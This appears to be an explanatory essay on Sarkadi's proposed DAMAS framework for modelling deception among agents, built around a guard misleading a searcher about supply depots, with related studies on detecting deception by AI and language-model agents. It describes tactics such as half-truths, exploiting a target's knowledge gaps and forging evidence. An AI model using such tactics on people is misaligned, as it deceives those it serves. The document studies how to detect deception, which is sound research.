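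His 2024 paper is a design, without a program or an experiment. He writes about what DAMAS would do "if developed".

### Requirements and layers

Sarkadi sets three requirements for the framework. The first is representational power: it must represent enough to answer what-if questions, such as whether the searcher would still have gone to East if someone had corrected the old sign. It must therefore represent the environment, the agents, what they can communicate, and their knowledge, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. It must also show how changes in the environment affect beliefs, and how agents cause those changes, on purpose or by accident.

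The framework must also be modular and scalable, so that developers can add a new kind of agent, environment or organisation without rewriting the existing ones. Finally, it must be usable. Analysts who don't program should be able to ask why something happened and get an answer that suits what they already know.

Sarkadi's example of a layered design is JaCaMo, an existing platform that combines three tools. Programmers write the agents in Jason, the language of the car dealer program. They build the environment with CArtAgO, and describe the organisation, including its norms, with Moise. Sarkadi does not work through an example, but the depot case could be divided among the layers like this:

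| Layer | What it would contain | A change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The guard's beliefs, goals and model of the searcher; the searcher's rule that trucks bring supplies | Remove the guard's wish that the searcher fail |
| Environment | Two depots, the truck, its tracks and the outdated sign | Correct the sign |
| Organisation | A norm that guards report every delivery in full | Fine guards who leave something out |

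A programmer could make any of these changes without editing the other two layers. But the layers' effects still depend on each other, since a fine would change nothing unless the guard's program took fines into account.

### What two agents think of each other

At the interaction level, Sarkadi sorts models by what each agent thinks of the other. In one-way deception, Alice tries to make Bob believe something she thinks is false, and Bob does not realise she is doing so. The guard's lie and his half-truth about the truck belong here, as does most of the work on logic and dialogue.

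In counter-deception, Bob sees through Alice's deception and tries to make her think it has worked. For example, the searcher could thank the guard, set off towards East, and double back to West once the guard stops watching. Interrogators use a similar trick when they pretend to know something so that a suspect confirms it. The searcher could say, "I've seen the delivery note for West," and watch how the guard reacts.

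The guard may foresee this, the searcher may foresee that the guard will, and so on. Sarkadi calls this recursive interaction. Citing simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, he says that if agents only add such layers, only the one who reasons more deeply has an advantage. The depot game is an exception, because a guard can lose by overestimating how deeply the searcher reasons.

Since people can't reason through endless layers, Sarkadi also describes partly recursive interaction, in which the deceiver looks for a gap in the target's knowledge. Suppose the searcher has never considered that a truck might stop at two depots. The guard can exploit this by simulating how the searcher's beliefs would change after each possible remark, without working out what the searcher thinks the guard thinks. Sarkadi gives the story game between a deceiver and an interrogator as an example of such a model,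 and describes it as preliminary work.

Self-deception seems paradoxical in this scheme. If deceivers need a model of their target, self-deceivers need a model of themselves. Sarkadi assumes that this model would be complete, so it would include the plan to deceive, which would defeat the plan. He cites Andrew Jones, who found special cases of self-deception that are logically consistent. Another way to avoid the paradox is to drop the assumption of complete self-knowledge. A guard with a poor memory could write "East" in his diary, forget that he made it up, and believe it a month later.

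### One or many deceivers, one or many targets

For larger groups, Sarkadi distinguishes three cases and mostly asks questions about them. When several deceivers share one target, they must decide who lies, who tells the truth and in what order. He asks whether adding deceivers helps or hinders the deception.

Adding guards could make the lie more convincing but also make a contradiction more likely. Suppose the searcher starts with no opinion, assumes that each guard is independently right 60 per cent of the time, and will go to East only if at least 75 per cent sure. One guard who says "East" makes the searcher 60 per cent sure, two make it 69 per cent and three make it 77 per cent, so it takes three guards to send the searcher to East. But if each guard has a 10 per cent chance of contradicting the agreed story, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the three will. A fourth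 guard is not needed and would raise this chance to 34 per cent.

Repetition does seem to matter with human targets. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that examined 21 factors known to help deceivers and focused on two: repeating a falsehood through several channels, and emotional pressure such as urgency or appeals to the target's ego. The aim is to define these factors formally so that an AI system can detect attempts at manipulation.

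A single deceiver with many targets has a different problem, because one remark may reach them all. The remark about the truck misleads a searcher who associates trucks with supplies, but it reveals West to another searcher who knows that this driver always finishes his round there. Sarkadi also asks how a deceiver could exploit the fact that some targets share information and others don't.

When there are many deceivers and many targets, agents can choose which role to play. Sarkadi places the public goods game here. A newer example, *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), simulates 900 agents that copy successful neighbours. In its main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller and loses 0.15 to an investigator. A truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator, who gives up some payoff to check an honest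 claim. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Song and colleagues then added AI agents that never changed strategy. When 13 per cent of the agents on a square grid were permanent truth-tellers, about 85 per cent of the others became deceivers. When 29 per cent were permanent investigators, 66 per cent of the others became truth-tellers. The payoffs suggest that permanent truth-tellers help deceivers spread by reducing the number of investigators, the only agents that beat deceivers. Permanent investigators likewise help truth-tellers spread by reducing the number of deceivers, the only agents that beat truth-tellers. In networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, 2 per cent permanent truth-tellers were enough to turn 89 per cent of the others into deceivers.

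These agents have payoffs but no beliefs, so an analyst could not use the model to study what an agent said or why another agent was deceived. DAMAS would have to connect models like this one to models of individual minds.

### From a society's trust to one guard's lie

Sarkadi does not specify such a connection, but two of his own models offer a simple one. Suppose the searcher trusts the guard exactly as much as the trust score from the public goods game indicates. That score can then go straight into the dialogue model's estimate of success. If the guard reads the searcher's trust without error (a skill of 1) and has a confidence of 0.7 in his model of the searcher, his estimate with $n_D$ open defectors among 100 agents is

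$$P(\theta) = \frac{100-n_D}{100}\times 1 \times 0.7$$

With 20 open defectors, trust is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.56. With 60, trust falls to 0.4 and the estimate to 0.28, just above the threshold of 0.25 at which a reckless guard lies. A cautious guard, whose threshold is 0.75, never lies here, because even complete trust gives an estimate of only 0.7.

The searcher's reaction also depends on trust. In the table, no truck has come, the supplies are in West, and the guard is reckless and has a correct model of the searcher. The searcher asks him whether a truck unloaded at East. As in the dialogue model, a searcher who does not trust the guard enough believes the opposite of his answer.

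| Open defectors | Trust | Guard's estimate | Guard's answer | Credulous searcher | Sceptical searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | Lies | Misled | Misled |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Lies | Misled | Not misled |
| 65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | Tells the truth | Not misled | Misled |

As the society gets worse, scepticism at first protects the searcher. Once the guard has given up lying, scepticism makes the searcher reject a true answer. This rejection depends on the dialogue model's odd rule for sceptics. Neither model produces the whole pattern alone.

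So far the society affects the guard but not the reverse. Because hidden deceivers do not lower the trust score, the guard's estimate would rise to 0.7 if all the open defectors learned to hide their defection. To let lies affect the society, a modeller could count a deceiver as an open defector once a searcher catches him. In a society that starts with 20 open defectors, reckless guards would then keep lying until searchers had caught 45 deceivers. Sarkadi says narrow models miss this kind of effect between levels, but the modeller still has to supply the rule that produces it.

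### Explaining events with stories and arguments

To work out what happened in a real case, which a simulation alone cannot show, Sarkadi recommends a method by Floris Bex that combines stories with arguments. Suppose the searcher has found East empty and an inspector wants to know why. In one story, the guard knew that the truck had driven on to West and mentioned only its first stop to mislead the searcher. In another, the guard went off duty before the truck left East and told the searcher everything he knew.

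Each story consists of smaller ones, such as how the guard learned about the second stop. The inspector supports these with arguments based on evidence, which Bex calls anchoring. If the guard's signature is on the noon delivery note at West, it anchors the claim that he knew. The inspector can challenge this argument, perhaps because guards often sign for each other, and then look for a witness. Inference to the best explanation means choosing the story whose parts have the strongest support.

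DAMAS would add simulated guards who want to help, so the inspector could compare what they say about the truck with the real guard's remark. The remark is evidence of deception if helpful guards nearly always mention both stops, but shows little if they usually mention only the first. The inspector could also ask what would have prevented the mistake. Sarkadi wants the framework to retell events from the viewpoint of one agent, of several, or of an observer who knows everything. He imagines artificial storytellers that answer analysts' questions and adapt their accounts to what each analyst already knows.

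The value of these comparisons depends on how well the guards are simulated. Sarkadi's claim that DAMAS could ensure "bias-free" analysis is too strong, and he himself warns that building models on biased theories leads to errors. He proposes comparing the simulation with outside evidence, finding the level at which it goes wrong, and having AI experts revise that part.

Deceivers can also create evidence. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) discusses adversaries who predict how an analyst will reason and imitate someone else's usual behaviour, so that the evidence points to the wrong culprit. For example, the guard could forge a colleague's signature on the delivery note. Sarkadi suggests counting the items of evidence that confirm or contradict a story, but a forger can add as many confirming items as he likes. DAMAS would have an advantage because it includes models of deceivers. The inspector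 could add a story in which the guard planted the note and ask what else such a guard would have done, although this would not help if the guard had planned for that question too.

### What exists so far

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation or evaluation of the whole framework. Sarkadi has worked on several of its parts, including Song and colleagues' population model and the checks for manipulation he developed with Alon and others. A fellowship project, "Enhancing deception analysis with storytelling AI", covered the explanatory part. King's College London's *Stefan Sarkadi* describes the project as a continuation of his doctoral thesis.

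*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), which Sarkadi co-wrote, still lists deception as an open problem and does not mention DAMAS. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose what a person believes or wants, while a separate structure records the evidence for each proposal, how uncertain it is and how it has changed. This could make DAMAS easier to build, because a language model could suggest many rules like the searcher's rule about trucks. Mirsky and colleagues add that someone would still have to check them.

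Others have begun work on frameworks separately from DAMAS. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, writes that a comprehensive framework for deceptive agents is still lacking and offers one based on game theory, information theory and machine-learning security. *OpenDeception* is a working framework with a narrower purpose. It has 50 scenarios of deception in conversations between people and AI, one program that infers deceptive intent from an agent's reasoning, and another that estimates the user's susceptibility. DAMAS is supposed to represent both intent and susceptibility, as well as a society with its own norms, which *OpenDeception* does not cover.

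### Objections and replies

The proposal includes little about movement. Sarkadi suggests using the type of robot to calculate how likely deception is. If one type misled people in 30 per cent of past encounters, for example, DAMAS could start from that figure. But the figure is the same whether the robot turns towards West or East, so it doesn't help a searcher work out where this robot is going. The environment layer can record the robot's position, and Sarkadi explicitly requires changes in the environment to affect beliefs, so adding a goal-recognition module like Masters and Sardina's would be consistent with the design. A developer would still need a rule for combining the route with what the robot says.

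A shared platform also does not ensure that the models' terms have the same meaning. The link between trust and the guard's choice depends on the assumption that the searcher's trust in him equals the society's score. But a searcher he fooled yesterday might trust him at 0.1 even if the society's score for him is 0.8.

"Communicative skill" is even more ambiguous. In the dialogue model it is the ability to read someone's trust, while in the public goods game it reduces the cost of deceiving and is usually 0.5. If a programmer treated the two as the same and used 0.5 in the guard's estimate, the estimate would fall from 0.56 to 0.28 with 20 open defectors, and from 0.28 to 0.14 with 60. With 60, the reckless guard would switch to telling the truth.

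The best reply is that connecting the models would help researchers find such conflicts, although it could not settle them. As long as the models stay in separate papers, nobody has to decide whether the two skills are the same. A modular framework could also store each quantity under its own name and require an explicit rule to convert one into another.

The theories of deception behind DAMAS come from research on people and may not fit language-model agents. Sarkadi suggests measuring cognitive load by the number and complexity of the operations an agent performs. But a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether it is lying or telling the truth. Lying therefore takes more computation only if the model writes a longer answer or a longer plan first. It is also unclear whether a language model that is told a lie believes it by default, as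 people do in Truth-Default Theory, or whether urgency makes it careless.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the human theories are still useful. Saad and colleagues used Information Manipulation Theory 2, Interpersonal Deception Theory, Truth-Default Theory and philosophers' work on lying and bullshit to draw up 37 tactics, from sharing evidence to outright lies. Language models then wrote dialogue for 250 games of a simplified Avalon, with a tactic assigned to each speaker. They also wrote an investigator's reasoning about who was deceiving whom. Saad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the dialogue and reasoning. On 25 new games from the same source, the best trained version identified deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5.

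The researchers' procedure set each speaker's tactic in the first round, and GPT-5.2 revised the tactics in later rounds. Because the model worked with the researchers' categories, the games do not show that language models would use these tactics without being told to. The trained detectors may also have done well partly because the new games resembled the training games. A better test used 20 games played by people, and every trained version did better than the untrained model on them. The theories therefore seem to help a machine detect deceptive people, which DAMAS also needs to do in a society of people and machines.

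The table compares DAMAS with the checklist for a joint model. "Planned" means Sarkadi includes a feature in the design, even if he does not explain how to compute it.

| A joint model needs | DAMAS | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nested beliefs | Planned | Part of the first requirement |
| Graded beliefs | Partly planned | Degrees of trust, but no rule connecting them to belief |
| Intention | Planned | Agents with explicit goals; analysts should be able to tell intended from unintended deception |
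| Payoffs | Planned | Strategic and population models |
| Words and movements as evidence in one belief update | No | Robot type affects only the likelihood of deception |
| Trust that changes with experience | Open question | Sarkadi asks how it would change |
| Behaviour that spreads through a population | Planned | Evolutionary simulations |
| Predictions that data can refute | Not yet | No working version to test |

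Researchers could test the link between trust and the guard's choice without building the rest of the framework. If the link holds, a reckless guard lies when there are 64 open defectors and is honest when there are 65. An experimenter could tell people playing the guard how many members of a group openly refuse to cooperate, vary that number, and record how often each player lies. If players gradually lied less as the number rose, instead of stopping suddenly, the fixed threshold would be wrong.
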